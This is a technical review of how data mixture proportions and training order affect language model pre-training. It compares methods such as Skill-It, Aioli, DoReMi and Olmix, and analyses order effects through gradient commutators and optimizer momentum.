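In the published version, Chen and colleagues also tested how accurate the graph needs to be. For LEGO, measuring the links with a quarter of the training steps gave a final loss of 0.019 instead of 0.021. For the unseen categories, cutting each measurement run from 600 steps to 50 left the result almost unchanged. When they added random noise to every entry of A, Skill-It outperformed the baselines until the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.13.

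This is convenient for users of the method, but it makes it harder to argue that individual links matter. In the graph for the unseen categories, the strongest links were only about 0.14, so noise of 0.13 would obscure most of the differences between them.

For LEGO, even the shortened measurement runs took 15,000 steps in total, 2.5 times as many as the main run. Chen and colleagues therefore gave random sampling 15,000 extra steps. Its average loss was still 0.510 after 21,000 steps, compared with 0.019 for Skill-It after 6,000. In a similar comparison on the unseen categories, random sampling with extra training reached a loss of 2.541, compared with 2.538 for Skill-It, closing about half of the original gap.

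The LEGO comparison shows that more training on a badly unbalanced dataset is a poor use of compute. Equal sampling had already reached a loss of 0.046 in 6,000 steps without a graph, so the comparison doesn't show that measuring the links was worth the compute. Running equal sampling for the full 21,000 steps would settle this.

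## Whether the measured links improve training

Most of Skill-It's gains came from balancing the skills, which stratified sampling does by drawing equally from each skill, without a graph. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues compared Skill-It and three other methods of choosing a mixture with stratified sampling on ordinary pre-training text. None of the four beat stratified sampling on every dataset. Two of the researchers, Mayee Chen and Christopher Ré, had also worked on Skill-It.

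### One formula behind four methods

DoReMi (Xie and colleagues, 2023) is designed to avoid poor results on any slice. It trains a reference model on equal proportions, then trains a second model that gives more weight to slices where its loss is still above the reference model's. The final run uses the average of those weights as its mixture. DoGE (Fan and colleagues, 2023) gives more weight to slices whose gradients point in the same direction as those on the text the developer cares about. The data mixing laws method (Ye and colleagues, 2024) trains models on several fixed mixtures, fits a formula for the loss on each slice, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

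Chen, Hu and colleagues showed how to write all four methods as one problem. Each method minimises the average loss across slices, given a mixing law that says how the losses depend on the mixture. For Skill-It, DoReMi and DoGE, the law for one round of training is

Lⱼ(t+1) = Lⱼ(t) − Σᵢ Aᵢⱼpᵢ

up to an overall scale. Here Aᵢⱼ is the amount of loss on slice j that a round of training on slice i alone would remove. Starting from the current mixture q, all three methods shift weight towards the slices with the largest row totals in A:

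pᵢ ∝ qᵢ exp(η Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ)

Data mixing laws treat the whole run as one round and put the sum inside an exponential:

Lⱼ = cⱼ + bⱼ exp(−Σᵢ Aᵢⱼpᵢ)

Much of the difference between the methods is therefore in how they fill in the matrix.

| Method | Entry Aᵢⱼ | Extra training runs for m slices |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-It | Fractional fall in the loss on j after training on i alone, times the current loss on j | m |
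| DoReMi | How far the loss on i exceeds the reference model's if i = j, otherwise zero | 2 |
| DoGE | Inner product of the current gradients on i and j | 1 |
| Data mixing laws | Fitted to the final losses of complete runs | At least m + 1 |

DoReMi has no links between slices. The shared formula describes what the methods do, but they were built for different goals. DoReMi aims to improve performance on the worst slice, so a test based on average loss puts it at a disadvantage.

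### Six comparisons with equal sampling

The tests used models with 160 million parameters and text from SlimPajama. Five of the six datasets combined two or three of SlimPajama's seven sources, and the sixth used all of them. Each method could use up to ten extra full-length runs to find a mixture. The table shows the change in average perplexity from stratified sampling, so negative numbers are improvements.

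| Dataset | Skill-It | DoReMi | DoGE | Data mixing laws | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | −0.33 | −0.31 | +0.42 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| GitHub, C4 | +0.55 | +5.30 | +0.18 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
| Books, StackExchange | −0.73 | −0.22 | −0.68 | −0.64 | −0.44 |
| ArXiv, Books, StackExchange | −0.57 | −0.39 | +1.84 | −0.60 | −0.23 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | −0.20 | +6.90 | +0.60 | +0.24 | −0.20 |
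| All seven sources | −0.18 | +0.70 | +0.95 | +1.64 | −0.24 |

Skill-It did best of the four earlier methods. It beat stratified sampling on five of the six datasets and lost only on the sixth, GitHub and C4, where its perplexity was 1.5% higher. Aioli, the new method from Chen, Hu and colleagues, beat stratified sampling on all six, lowering perplexity by an average of 0.27 points. Skill-It's average improvement was nearly as large, at 0.24 points including its loss, and it clearly beat Aioli on three datasets. However, Aioli was more consistent and needed no extra training runs.

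All these gains are small. Aioli lowered perplexity by between 0.5% and 1.2%. On the full SlimPajama, Skill-It's 0.7% improvement took seven extra full-length runs, so the procedure used about eight times as much compute as stratified sampling. The models were also trained very little. With 16,384 tokens per step, the runs on two or three sources covered about 82 million tokens, or half a token per parameter. The benefit of measured links could be larger or smaller in models trained for a normal length of time.

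Chen, Hu and colleagues then limited the search to half a training run in total, which is closer to what a developer might accept. With this limit, Skill-It did worse than stratified sampling on three of the six datasets, including the full SlimPajama, where its perplexity was 26.73 compared with 26.43. The other methods did even worse there. Data mixing laws reached 37.70, although its formula fits well when it has enough data.

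Short runs can mislead because the value of a slice changes with the amount of training. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) showed cases in which the ranking of domains from small runs reversed when they trained on ten times as much data. Curves fitted to the small runs for StackExchange and Hacker News also failed to predict the losses at the larger scale. These examples don't establish how often reversals happen. Yuan and colleagues also found that DoReMi's weights fluctuated widely during training, so their final average depends on noisy signals.

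### How well the formula fits

Chen, Hu and colleagues asked whether the mixing law was wrong or the methods failed because they estimated its matrix badly. To test the linear law on two or three sources, they trained models on one mixture for 2,000 steps, then continued training on a range of mixtures for 100 more steps. A matrix fitted to these results predicted the losses well, with an average R² of 0.947 over the six datasets. The exponential law, fitted to complete runs, had an R² of 0.991.

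The methods' matrices were often far from the fitted ones. On the datasets with two or three sources, the similarity between a method's row totals and the fitted row totals accounted for about half of the variation in its results (R² = 0.491). This measure of similarity was crude because half of it was a rank correlation, which can only be 1 or −1 when there are two slices.

Skill-It builds its graph from runs on a single slice, where every other slice's share is zero. This is probably one source of error in its matrix. The linear law works for mixtures that contain some of every slice, but Chen, Hu and colleagues found that it can break down when a slice's share is zero.

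The table shows one fitted matrix, for a model that had trained for 2,000 steps on 40% ArXiv and 60% StackExchange.

| Training on | Fall in ArXiv loss | Fall in StackExchange loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 0.249 | 0.025 | 0.274 |
| StackExchange | 0.058 | 0.224 | 0.282 |

Training on either source slightly helps with the other. These links change which source looks more valuable, since ArXiv scores higher, 0.284 to 0.238, in a matrix fitted without them. The effect is larger for GitHub and C4 after training on 60% GitHub. C4 scores higher in the full matrix, 0.131 to 0.109, but GitHub scores higher in the matrix without links, 0.135 to 0.098. This is the best evidence in *Aioli* that links between slices matter for choosing a mixture.

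But neither link in the table would be an edge under the pairwise rule. Training on StackExchange would have to improve the model on ArXiv papers more than training on ArXiv papers does, and it improves the model less than a quarter as much.

When a model trains on a mixture of books and C4, its loss on books starts to rise once the share of books passes a certain point, so the model predicts books better if some of its training text comes from C4. The original definition of a skills graph is meant to capture this kind of help, but neither mixing law can represent it. The linear law's R² drops to 0.72 and the exponential law's to 0.56. Chen, Hu and colleagues point out that this happens at extreme mixtures, which rarely matter when minimising average loss. It matters more to a developer who wants a model that specialises in books.

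The linear law also fits worse later in training. For a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that had finished pre-training, the R² was 0.83. For a mixture of nine instruction tasks, it was 0.42, and it was especially low for tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns these tasks quickly, after which more examples don't reliably help. Skill-It seemed most promising for task types like these.

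### Estimating the links during training

Aioli keeps the linear law but measures a new matrix in every round, using the model it is already training.

1. For each slice, set up a mixture made mostly of that slice, with a little of the others.
2. Train on these mixtures in short bursts, in random order. After each burst, record how far the loss on every slice fell.
3. Average the results for each mixture and solve for the entries of A.
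4. Update the proportions using the row totals of A, and train on the new mixture for the rest of the round.

Suppose there are two slices, and the mixtures for measurement are 90:10 and 10:90. The loss on slice 2 falls by 0.02 with the first mixture and 0.10 with the second. The entries must then satisfy

0.9A₁₂ + 0.1A₂₂ = 0.02
0.1A₁₂ + 0.9A₂₂ = 0.10

which gives A₁₂ = 0.01 and A₂₂ = 0.11. Training on slice 1 helps with slice 2 about a tenth as much as training on slice 2 itself.

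This takes no extra training runs, but the model has to compute its loss on every slice after each burst. The measurements are also less clean than those from separate runs, because all the bursts change the same model. The random order should stop this from consistently favouring one slice.

When Chen, Hu and colleagues used Aioli to adjust mixtures that the other methods had found in short training runs, perplexity improved in 28 of 30 cases. The average improvement was 1.2 points, but a few very bad starting mixtures account for much of that, and the median was about 0.4.

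Measuring the links repeatedly makes sense only if they change. For an equal mix of GitHub and C4, the fitted matrix favoured GitHub at step 2,000, by 0.135 to 0.098. By step 4,000 it favoured C4, but only by 0.017 to 0.016, so the evidence for a reversal is weak. For ArXiv and StackExchange, the favoured source was the same at both checkpoints.

Even a perfect matrix might not give the best mixture, because Aioli, like Skill-It, chooses greedily. Greedy choices fell short on one of three datasets, GitHub and C4, where Chen, Hu and colleagues split training into two halves and tried 81 combinations of mixtures. Picking the best mixture for each half in turn led to 60% GitHub followed by 40%, with a perplexity of 36.5. The best combination was 30% followed by 60%, with a perplexity of 34.7. This result comes from a single random seed, but the gap is more than five times Aioli's gain on the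 same two sources.

### An explanation without prerequisites

A mixing law can fit well without explaining why the loss on one slice depends on the shares of the others. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer an explanation in which no skill is a prerequisite for another. They start from the idea, developed by Michaud and colleagues, that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the most common. They give each domain a list of skills ordered from common to rare. All the lists begin with the same skills, which might include basic grammar and logic, and have no others in common.

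A model has room for only N skills. If it learns the first xᵢ skills on the list for domain i, the skills it misses add cᵢxᵢ^(−bᵢ) to its loss on that domain, where cᵢ and bᵢ are constants. Training divides the available room to minimise the loss on the mixture:

minimise Σᵢ pᵢcᵢxᵢ^(−bᵢ), subject to Σᵢ (xᵢ − H) ≤ N − H and xᵢ ≥ H

where H is the number of shared skills. Raising a domain's share makes its rare skills more valuable, so the model learns more of them and gives up rare skills from other domains.

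This competition can look like a link between skills. Take three domains with cᵢ = bᵢ = 1, ignore the shared skills, and let N be 100. The best division then gives each domain capacity in proportion to the square root of its share of the data. With shares of 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36, the model learns about 35 skills from domain 3. If domain 2's share goes to domain 1, the shares are 0.64, 0 and 0.36, and the model learns about 43 skills from domain 3. The model's loss on domain 3 falls by 19%, although that domain's share of the data hasn't changed.

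A matrix fitted to these two mixtures would show domain 1 helping domain 3 more than domain 2 does, even though the model has learned nothing about domain 3 from domain 1. Increasing domain 1's share takes up less room than reducing domain 2's share frees, because each additional skill from the same domain is rarer and less valuable. If domain 2 had taken over domain 1's share instead, the matrix would have shown domain 2 helping more.

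### Why limited capacity is not enough

Suppose a developer cares about the domains in proportions w₁, w₂ and so on, which need not match the training mixture. The developer wants the model to divide its room in the way that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢcᵢxᵢ^(−bᵢ)

Training solves the same problem with pᵢ in place of wᵢ. If the developer sets every pᵢ equal to wᵢ, training finds the ideal division. So if capacity were all that mattered, the best training mixture would always equal the target. Dai and Zheng reject this version because the best mixtures in experiments often differ a lot from the target.

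They therefore add a second term for noise. A model doesn't learn a skill perfectly the moment it has room for it, and its errors shrink as it sees more examples. With D training examples in total, the loss on domain i becomes

Lᵢ = cᵢxᵢ^(−bᵢ) + rᵢ(Dpᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ

where rᵢ and aᵢ describe how hard the domain is to learn, and Eᵢ is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The noise term depends only on the domain's own share. It pulls the best mixture away from the target and towards domains that are harder to learn. A small move away from the target costs almost nothing in capacity, because the capacity term is at its minimum there and so is nearly flat. Unless the noise terms happen to balance, some move will therefore pay off.

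This may also explain why stratified sampling is so hard to beat. When the score is the average loss across slices, the target is an equal mixture, and stratified sampling would be optimal if only the capacity term mattered. Other methods can do better only because of the noise term, or because training on one slice helps the model on another, an effect that Dai and Zheng's formula leaves out.

### How well this explanation predicts losses

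Dai and Zheng tested their formula on 64 1-billion-parameter models that the RegMix project had trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. They fitted each formula to some of the models and used it to predict the losses of the rest.

| Formula | Fitted parameters for 17 domains | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and noise | 85 | 1.53% |
| Capacity alone | 51 | 2.06% |
| Additive law (Shukor and colleagues) | 595 | 2.21% |
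| Exponential law (data mixing laws) | 323 | 6.99% |

The additive and exponential laws both have a separate parameter for the effect of each domain on every other domain. The formula with capacity and noise has no such parameters, yet it predicted the losses better. A developer can evidently forecast the effect of a mixture quite accurately without measuring any links between domains.

The links may still exist. The exponential law has 19 parameters per domain and the additive law has 35, and there were fewer than 64 models to fit them to, which could be too few to estimate a real pattern of links. The size of the exponential law's disadvantage also depends on the measure. Its mean absolute error was 0.059, close to the 0.051 for capacity alone, while the full formula's was 0.034.

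The formula was also useful for choosing mixtures. Dai and Zheng fitted it to models with 200 million parameters, used it to choose a mixture for a model with 700 million, and got a lower loss than with the additive law's mixture. In a second test, with seven domains, they fitted it to models with 122 million parameters and chose a mixture for a model with 1 billion. That mixture matched one that Shukor and colleagues had found using models of many sizes, including 1 billion parameters. These comparisons did not include Skill-It or Aioli.

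The assumption that rare skills never overlap is false, since a rare fact about Python could appear on both GitHub and StackExchange. To check how much this matters, Dai and Zheng generated artificial losses in which up to 40% of the rare skills were shared, and the error stayed low. But they chose the shared skills at random. Real overlap is probably concentrated in certain pairs of domains, such as code and programming questions, and a skills graph is meant to capture such patterns.

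### Reading the matrix as a skills graph

Dai and Zheng's formula can't explain the original demonstrations of links between skills. When a developer replaces some of the target text with other text, the formula's capacity and noise terms for the target both get worse. The formula therefore implies that training on the target alone is always best for the target. On LEGO, however, a model learned the third skill faster when two-thirds of its examples came from easier skills. Adding C4 to books is another exception. In both cases, one slice must help the model learn another.

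Both accounts could be right for different kinds of data. It is easiest to see training on one slice help with another when the model is still learning something the slices share. Dai and Zheng assume that the model has already learned the shared skills, which is more plausible for large models trained on broad web domains than for a small model learning to follow chains of letters.

A fitted matrix can't show which account applies. Its entries can reflect competition for capacity, and they change with the stage of training and the data mixture used so far. At step 2,000, for example, GitHub was more valuable than C4 if the model had trained on 50% GitHub, but less valuable if it had trained on 60%.

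A matrix can also produce a good mixture when the signs of its entries are wrong about every edge in the skills graph. An edge means that slice i helps with slice j at all, while the mixture depends on whether slice i helps more than other slices do. If a researcher adds 0.1 to every entry in column j, all the row totals rise by the same amount, and Skill-It or Aioli would choose the same proportions as before. In the exponential law, the data can't even determine the sign of an entry, because a change in bⱼ can cancel out the added constant.

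Even with a good mixing law, researchers need the direct comparison in the original definition to show that one skill helps with another. A developer who only wants a good mixture may not need that comparison.

### What developers do

Developers who have published their methods in detail tend to use regressions. For Olmo 3, Chen, Murray and colleagues used Olmix, which fits the exponential form of the mixing law. Its matrix links each training domain to each benchmark task but has no entries for the effect of one domain on another. They preferred this approach to DoReMi and DoGE partly because it is simpler and partly because *Aioli* had found problems with how those methods update their mixture weights.

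Each proxy model has 30 million parameters and trains on 3 billion tokens. The proxies' ranking of mixtures agreed closely with that of 1-billion-parameter models (a rank correlation of 0.90), while models with 1 million parameters were much less reliable (0.73). Unlike the short runs in *Aioli*, these proxies had the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the target model, which may be one reason their rankings matched those of the larger models.

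Chen, Murray and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) proxy runs for m domains, or 195 runs for 64 domains. Together, those 195 runs need about a sixth of the compute used to train one model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They would need well under 1% of the compute used to train a full-sized Olmo 3 model.

When Olmix uses the regression to choose a mixture, it limits how often the mixture can repeat a domain's text, typically to four times, and adds a penalty for moving away from the domains' natural proportions. Without the penalty, the chosen mixture had a better predicted score but a worse actual one, because the search favored mixtures whose scores the regression overestimated.

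In a test that imitated the development of Olmo 3, with 64 domains by the end, Olmix improved the average score on 52 tasks by about 12% compared with natural proportions. The score was based on the loss on correct answers. The best mixture also reached the baseline's final score in about a third of the steps. These gains are much larger than Aioli's, but the baseline was much weaker. Data in natural proportions is mostly web text, while the tasks include a lot of mathematics and code. Simply adding more of both would probably have produced some of the improvement.

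Olmix accounts for relations between domains when the data change. If developers add a new collection of code, it keeps most of the old proportions fixed but recalculates the share of web pages about software development, because those pages and the new code affect the same coding tasks. The two sources can partly substitute for each other, which is different from one being a prerequisite for the other.

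Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system, AutoMixer. Poolside had chosen the data mixture for its larger model, Laguna M.1, by hand, and found that the mixture repeated some valuable text too often. For Laguna XS.2, it trained about 60 proxy models of roughly 0.5 billion parameters, each on 60 billion tokens. It then fitted a separate non-linear regression for each group of abilities, such as coding or general knowledge, and searched for a better mixture near a hand-designed one.

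Compared with the hand-designed mixture, AutoMixer's mixture raised scores by 43% on the coding benchmark HumanEval+ and 41% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K in a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.5 trillion tokens. It also raised the score on LiveCodeBench, which wasn't used in the search, by 39%. Scores on four tests of common sense and basic science fell by 0.9% to 6.8%. The gains are impressive for a developer who mainly wants a coding model, but Poolside didn't report a comparison with equal sampling. The final mixture for XS.2 was 31% raw code, 25% web text and 25% synthetic data and text about code, with smaller shares for mathematics and other sources.

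Two examples can't show what the whole industry does. In their survey of data mixing, Chen, Miao and colleagues report that equal and proportional sampling are still the usual starting points, because they take almost no extra compute and behave predictably. They discuss Skill-It as a way of defining domains but leave it out of their main classification of mixing methods. They also conclude that learned mixtures usually beat simple rules by a significant margin, which seems to conflict with the results in *Aioli*. The difference may be partly because researchers tend to publish a method in the setting where it works, and the survey lists poor transfer between settings as a major obstacle.

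Developers of multilingual models often use temperature sampling, a compromise between equal and proportional sampling. It raises each slice's natural share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the shares stay as they are, and as T grows they approach equality. If one of two languages makes up 1% of the text, it gets about 4% of the training data at T = 1.43, the value for mBERT, and 20% at T = 3.33, the value for XLM-R. Skill-It's experiments lacked a simple blend of this kind as a baseline. For mmBERT, the developers raised T from 1.43 to 3.33 over the course of training, so that rare languages got a larger share towards the end.

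## What the order of data adds

The training schedule for mmBERT changed both the amount of text from rare languages and when that text appeared in training. Testing whether the timing mattered would have required a second run on the same text in a different order. Most comparisons of data mixtures don't test this either, because they change the proportions and shuffle everything.

### Three meanings of "order"

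Chen and colleagues started from the hypothesis that language models follow a "natural order" when they learn a set of skills. That phrase could mean the direction of an edge in the skills graph, the order in which a model acquires abilities, or the order in which it sees the data.

An edge points from one skill to another, but the test for an edge mixes both skills' data from the first training step, so neither skill comes first in time. Acquisition order is the order in which a model's abilities pass some threshold during training, and it exists even when the data are shuffled. Presentation order is the order in which the training program feeds data to the model. Developers can set presentation order directly, but they can only observe edge directions and acquisition order.

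These orders can differ. In three-digit addition, there is an edge from the tens digit to the ones digit, but a model could still get the ones digit right first, and it might learn both fastest from shuffled data.

In the strict sense, an order effect is the difference between a model trained on A then B and one trained on B then A, with the same examples in both runs.

### Two gradient steps in either order

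The simplest order effect comes from two steps of plain gradient descent, one on slice A and one on slice B. Let g_A and g_B be the two gradients at the starting point θ, and let H_A and H_B be the Hessians there. After a step on A, the model is at θ − ηg_A. The gradient of B at this new point is roughly g_B − ηH_B g_A, because the Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The second step subtracts η times this new gradient, so

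θ_AB ≈ θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

The same reasoning for the opposite order gives

θ_BA ≈ θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

Everything cancels except the last terms:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The expression in brackets is a commutator, or Lie bracket. It measures how much the result of two operations depends on their order. The approximation error shrinks with η³.

For example, a model might have one parameter x, which starts at 0, and a learning rate of 0.1. Its loss on A is ½(x − 1)², lowest at x = 1, and its loss on B is ½(x + 1)², lowest at x = −1. The starting gradients are −1 for A and 1 for B, and both second derivatives are 1.

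| | A then B | B then A |
|---|---|---|
| x after the first step | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Gradient for the second step | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| x after the second step | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The endpoints differ by −0.02, and the formula gives 0.1² × (−1 − 1) = −0.02. The match is exact because these losses have constant curvature. In each order, the model ends slightly closer to the minimum of the slice that came last, because the first step moved it away from that minimum and made the second step larger.

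This effect is small compared with that of proportions. Replacing the step on B with a second step on A would take the model to 0.19, a change about ten times as large as that from swapping the order. Proportions affect the terms with a single η, while order affects only the η² term.

Order matters much more when each slice comes in one long run than when the slices are finely mixed. If the model takes 20 steps on A and then 20 on B, it ends at −0.77, and in the opposite order it ends at 0.77. If it alternates between single steps on A and B, again with 20 on each, it ends at about −0.05 or 0.05, depending on which slice comes first. For long blocks, the two-step formula gets the sign of the effect right but the size wrong. Scaled up to 20 steps on each slice, it predicts a gap of 8, while the real gap is 1.54.

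### Predicting the better order

A developer usually cares about the loss on some target E, not about where the parameters end up. The difference in that loss is approximately

L_E(θ_AB) − L_E(θ_BA) ≈ η²⟨g_E, H_B g_A − H_A g_B⟩

A negative value means A should come first. The inner product ⟨g_A, g_B⟩, which approximates the link between two slices, can't be used to determine their order because it is the same in both directions.

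*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) tested how often this expression has the right sign. Each test used two source slices and a target. Sweeney computed the expression at the starting point, except for g_E, which was measured at a point that both orders pass close to. Sweeney then trained one copy of the model in each order on the same batches. The table shows how often the expression correctly predicted which order gave the lower target loss, compared with 50% for guessing.

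| Training | 1 step on each source | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen | 98.1% | – | – | 73.1% | – |
| Preference tuning, same model | 98.9% | – | – | 72.2% | – |
| Next-token training, 1-billion-parameter Llama | 93.0% | 94.3% | 89.4% | 81.5% | 65.3% |

Preference tuning trains a model towards the better of two answers. The prediction becomes less accurate with longer training because it uses only the gradients and curvature at the start, and both change as the model's parameters change. The theory clearly works for a single step, and the predicted sign is still useful after 20 steps.

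But 20 steps is a very short run, and most of the tests updated only two weight matrices in the last layer, about 1% to 2% of the parameters. When Sweeney updated the matching matrices in the last eight layers of the Llama model, the accuracy was 80.9%. The order also often made little difference to the target loss. In one set of 1,020 tests, the target losses from the two orders differed by 0.0066 on average. On the quarter of next-token tests where order mattered most, the accuracy was higher than overall for two of the four language models and lower for the other two.

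The method also offers a way around the problem that stopped Richard White's proposed experiments on learners, where the number of possible orders quickly becomes too large to test. Sweeney scores each source using its own gradient and one extra calculation with its Hessian, then sorts the sources by score. With three sources, a version that compared all six orders found the best one in 87.5% of 200 tests. With 85 programming languages and Python as the target, the sorted order beat 99% of 500 random orders after one step on each language. With ten languages and five steps on each, it beat 86%. These percentiles don't measure how much lower the loss was than with random orders.

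### The same term and forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability during training on something new. If training on B damages a model's performance on A, the model does better on A when it trains on A last, so forgetting looks like an order effect. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested whether the size of the commutator predicts forgetting.

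Kwapong trained small image networks with plain gradient descent, first to tell one pair of classes apart (A) and then another pair (B), and measured the rise in test loss on A. The rank correlation between this rise and the gap between the two training orders was 0.96 to 1.00. Kwapong points out that this close match is nearly guaranteed by construction, since a network that trains on A last ends near its best possible loss on A.

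Predicting forgetting early in training on B is a harder test. Kwapong stored a small summary of A's gradient and curvature, discarded A's data, and computed the size of the commutator during roughly the first 5% of training on B. The table shows how strongly forgetting rank-correlates with this size and with a standard alternative, the penalty from elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The EWC penalty adds up how far the weights important for A have moved.

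| Setting | Commutator | EWC penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Slow forgetting, A well learned | 0.70 to 0.81 | 0.33 to 0.58 |
| Fast forgetting, A well learned | 0.40 to 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.84 |
| Slow forgetting, A half learned | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Fast forgetting, A half learned | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The commutator was the better predictor only when the network had learned A well and forgot it slowly, losing about 1% accuracy on average. When it forgot A quickly, the weights moved so far within a few steps that the stored summary no longer described A.

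Once a model has learned A, g_A is close to zero and the commutator is roughly −H_A g_B, which depends on how sharply the loss on A curves in the direction that training on B pushes the model. Kwapong found that this part alone predicted forgetting about as well as the whole commutator. If A is only half learned, moving up the slope of its loss does damage directly, and the commutator has no term for that. Most of a language model's skills are probably closer to half learned in the middle of pre-training, so the commutator may not predict forgetting there.

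### Optimisers with memory

The derivation so far assumes that each step depends only on the current gradient. In AdamW, the optimizer used to train most language models, each step also depends on earlier gradients. Sweeney's predictor was correct on only 57.1% of the Llama tests after 20 steps with AdamW, compared with 81.5% for plain gradient descent.

A likely reason is that memory creates a new and larger order effect, as Sweeney showed in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026). The simplest optimiser with memory uses momentum. It keeps a running average m of the gradients, updates it to βm + (1 − β)g at each step, and moves the parameters by −ηm. An early gradient stays in the average for many steps, while the last one has only one step to act. Over a run of K steps, the gradient at position r therefore has a total weight of

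1 − β^(K−r+1)

With β = 0.9 and 16 steps, the first gradient has a weight of 0.81 and the last has a weight of 0.10. These weights multiply η, while the commutator scales with η², so the effect of the unequal weights is larger than the commutator for short runs with a small learning rate.

Momentum can reverse the result. In the one-parameter example, with β = 0.9 and a running average that starts at zero, training on A then B ends at 0.0089, and training on B then A ends at −0.0089. In both cases the model ends closer to the minimum of the slice that came first. Most of the later gradient is still in the running average and would reach the parameters over the next few steps, so the effect lasts only if training stops or the optimiser is reset.

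On a language model with 1 billion parameters, the order effect scaled as the learning rate to the power of 0.998 when training used momentum and 1.988 when it didn't, very close to the predicted 1 and 2. So halving the learning rate cuts the order effect to about half with momentum and about a quarter without it.

This matters when comparing mixtures. Sweeney fine-tuned a small Llama model on 50:50 and 70:30 mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 different shuffles of each. The last column of the table uses Sweeney's formula to give the number of runs needed to detect a gap of the measured size 80% of the time at the 5% significance level.

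| Learning rate | Average gap in loss | Standard deviation from shuffling | Single comparisons with the wrong sign | Runs needed per mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.0016 | 0.0011 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 33.0% | 65 |
| 0.0002 | −0.0013 | 0.0042 | 43.7% | 174 |

These gaps are tiny, and a developer might reasonably ignore them. But someone who ran each mixture once could easily mistake a difference caused by the shuffle for one caused by the proportions.

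### Repeating the same order

Shuffling the training data keeps order effects small because most of them cancel. If each stretch of training has a random order, the effects add up like a random walk, so 10,000 stretches produce about 100 times the effect of one. If the order is biased in the same way in every stretch, the total could be up to 10,000 times the effect of one.

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) gives an extreme example. Small transformers were trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 9,973. They all trained on the same 300,000 examples, about 0.3% of all possible pairs, and only the order of the examples differed.

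| Order of examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| New random shuffle on every pass | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| One random shuffle, repeated on every pass | 99.5% within 659 passes |
| Designed order that groups nearby numbers, repeated | 99.5% within 659 passes |
| Sorted by answer, repeated | Did not learn the task |

One of the two successful orders was random, so the benefit can't have come from putting easy examples before hard ones. LeDoux attributes the benefit to the same H_B g_A term. When a batch always follows the same neighbour, this term pushes the model in a consistent direction across passes, but when the data is reshuffled each pass, the pushes largely cancel.

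This is the clearest case of order determining whether a model learns something, but it is a toy task with very sparse data and hundreds of passes. On an easier version, with a divisor of 97 and 26.5% of the possible sums, the model also learned from fresh shuffles, and the fixed orders were only about 20% faster in a single run. Language models usually see most of their pre-training text once or a few times, so a repeated order has little opportunity to build up an effect.

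### Training skills one after another

Chen and colleagues used two baselines to test the effect of skill order. They ranked the skills by difficulty for the starting model, then trained on them in sequence, from easy to hard in one baseline and from hard to easy in the other. Each stage also included some data from earlier skills, because the model forgot them otherwise.

| | Easy first | Hard first | Even mixture |
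|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO, average accuracy | 66.6% | 82.8% | 98.5% |
| LEGO skill 2, accuracy | 75.2% | 90.2% | 98.2% |
| LEGO skill 5, accuracy | 54.4% | 62.4% | 98.2% |
| Addition, average loss | 0.015 | 0.395 | 0.012 |
| Addition, hundreds digit, loss | 0.010 | 1.141 | 0.010 |

On LEGO, both sequences did much worse than the even mixture, though starting with the hard skills worked better than starting with the easy ones. After the easy-first run, the model was still close to chance on skills 3, 4 and 5. On addition, the easy-first sequence nearly matched the even mixture, while the hard-first sequence failed on the hundreds digit in at least some runs.

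These results count against a "natural order" in the sense that a model should master one skill before starting the next. Examples of the first two LEGO skills help a model learn the third, but the benefit appeared when the model trained on all three at once. Skill-It, which did slightly better than the even mixture, sequences skills only mildly, because it never drops one completely.

The baselines are a flawed test of order, though. GPT-Neo can't follow these chains before training, so its initial losses may not rank the skills by the number of steps they need, and "easy first" may not have meant skill 1, then skill 2, and so on. The sequences probably also changed each skill's share of the training data, because mixing in earlier skills adds examples of the first skill in later stages but no extra examples of the last.

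Two categories from Natural Instructions fit the explanation that early categories simply get more practice. Turning code into text, which has a very low loss, finished with a loss of 0.126 in the easy-first run, 1.232 in the hard-first run and 0.178 with the even mixture. Irony detection, which has a high loss, finished at 3.889 in the easy-first run, 2.099 in the hard-first run and 2.680 with the even mixture. If the ranking put code near the easy end and irony near the hard end, each category had its lowest final loss when it came early.

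The LEGO figures also come from the preprint. The baselines that ranked individual examples did much better in the published version, so the gap between easy-first and hard-first ordering may not be stable either.

### The order in which models acquire abilities

Developers normally shuffle pre-training data, yet models still acquire abilities in a fairly regular order. Liu and colleagues call this regularity an implicit curriculum. They took about 20 checkpoints from each model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of pre-training, and recorded when the model first reached 80% accuracy on each task. Composite tasks sometimes emerged before their parts.

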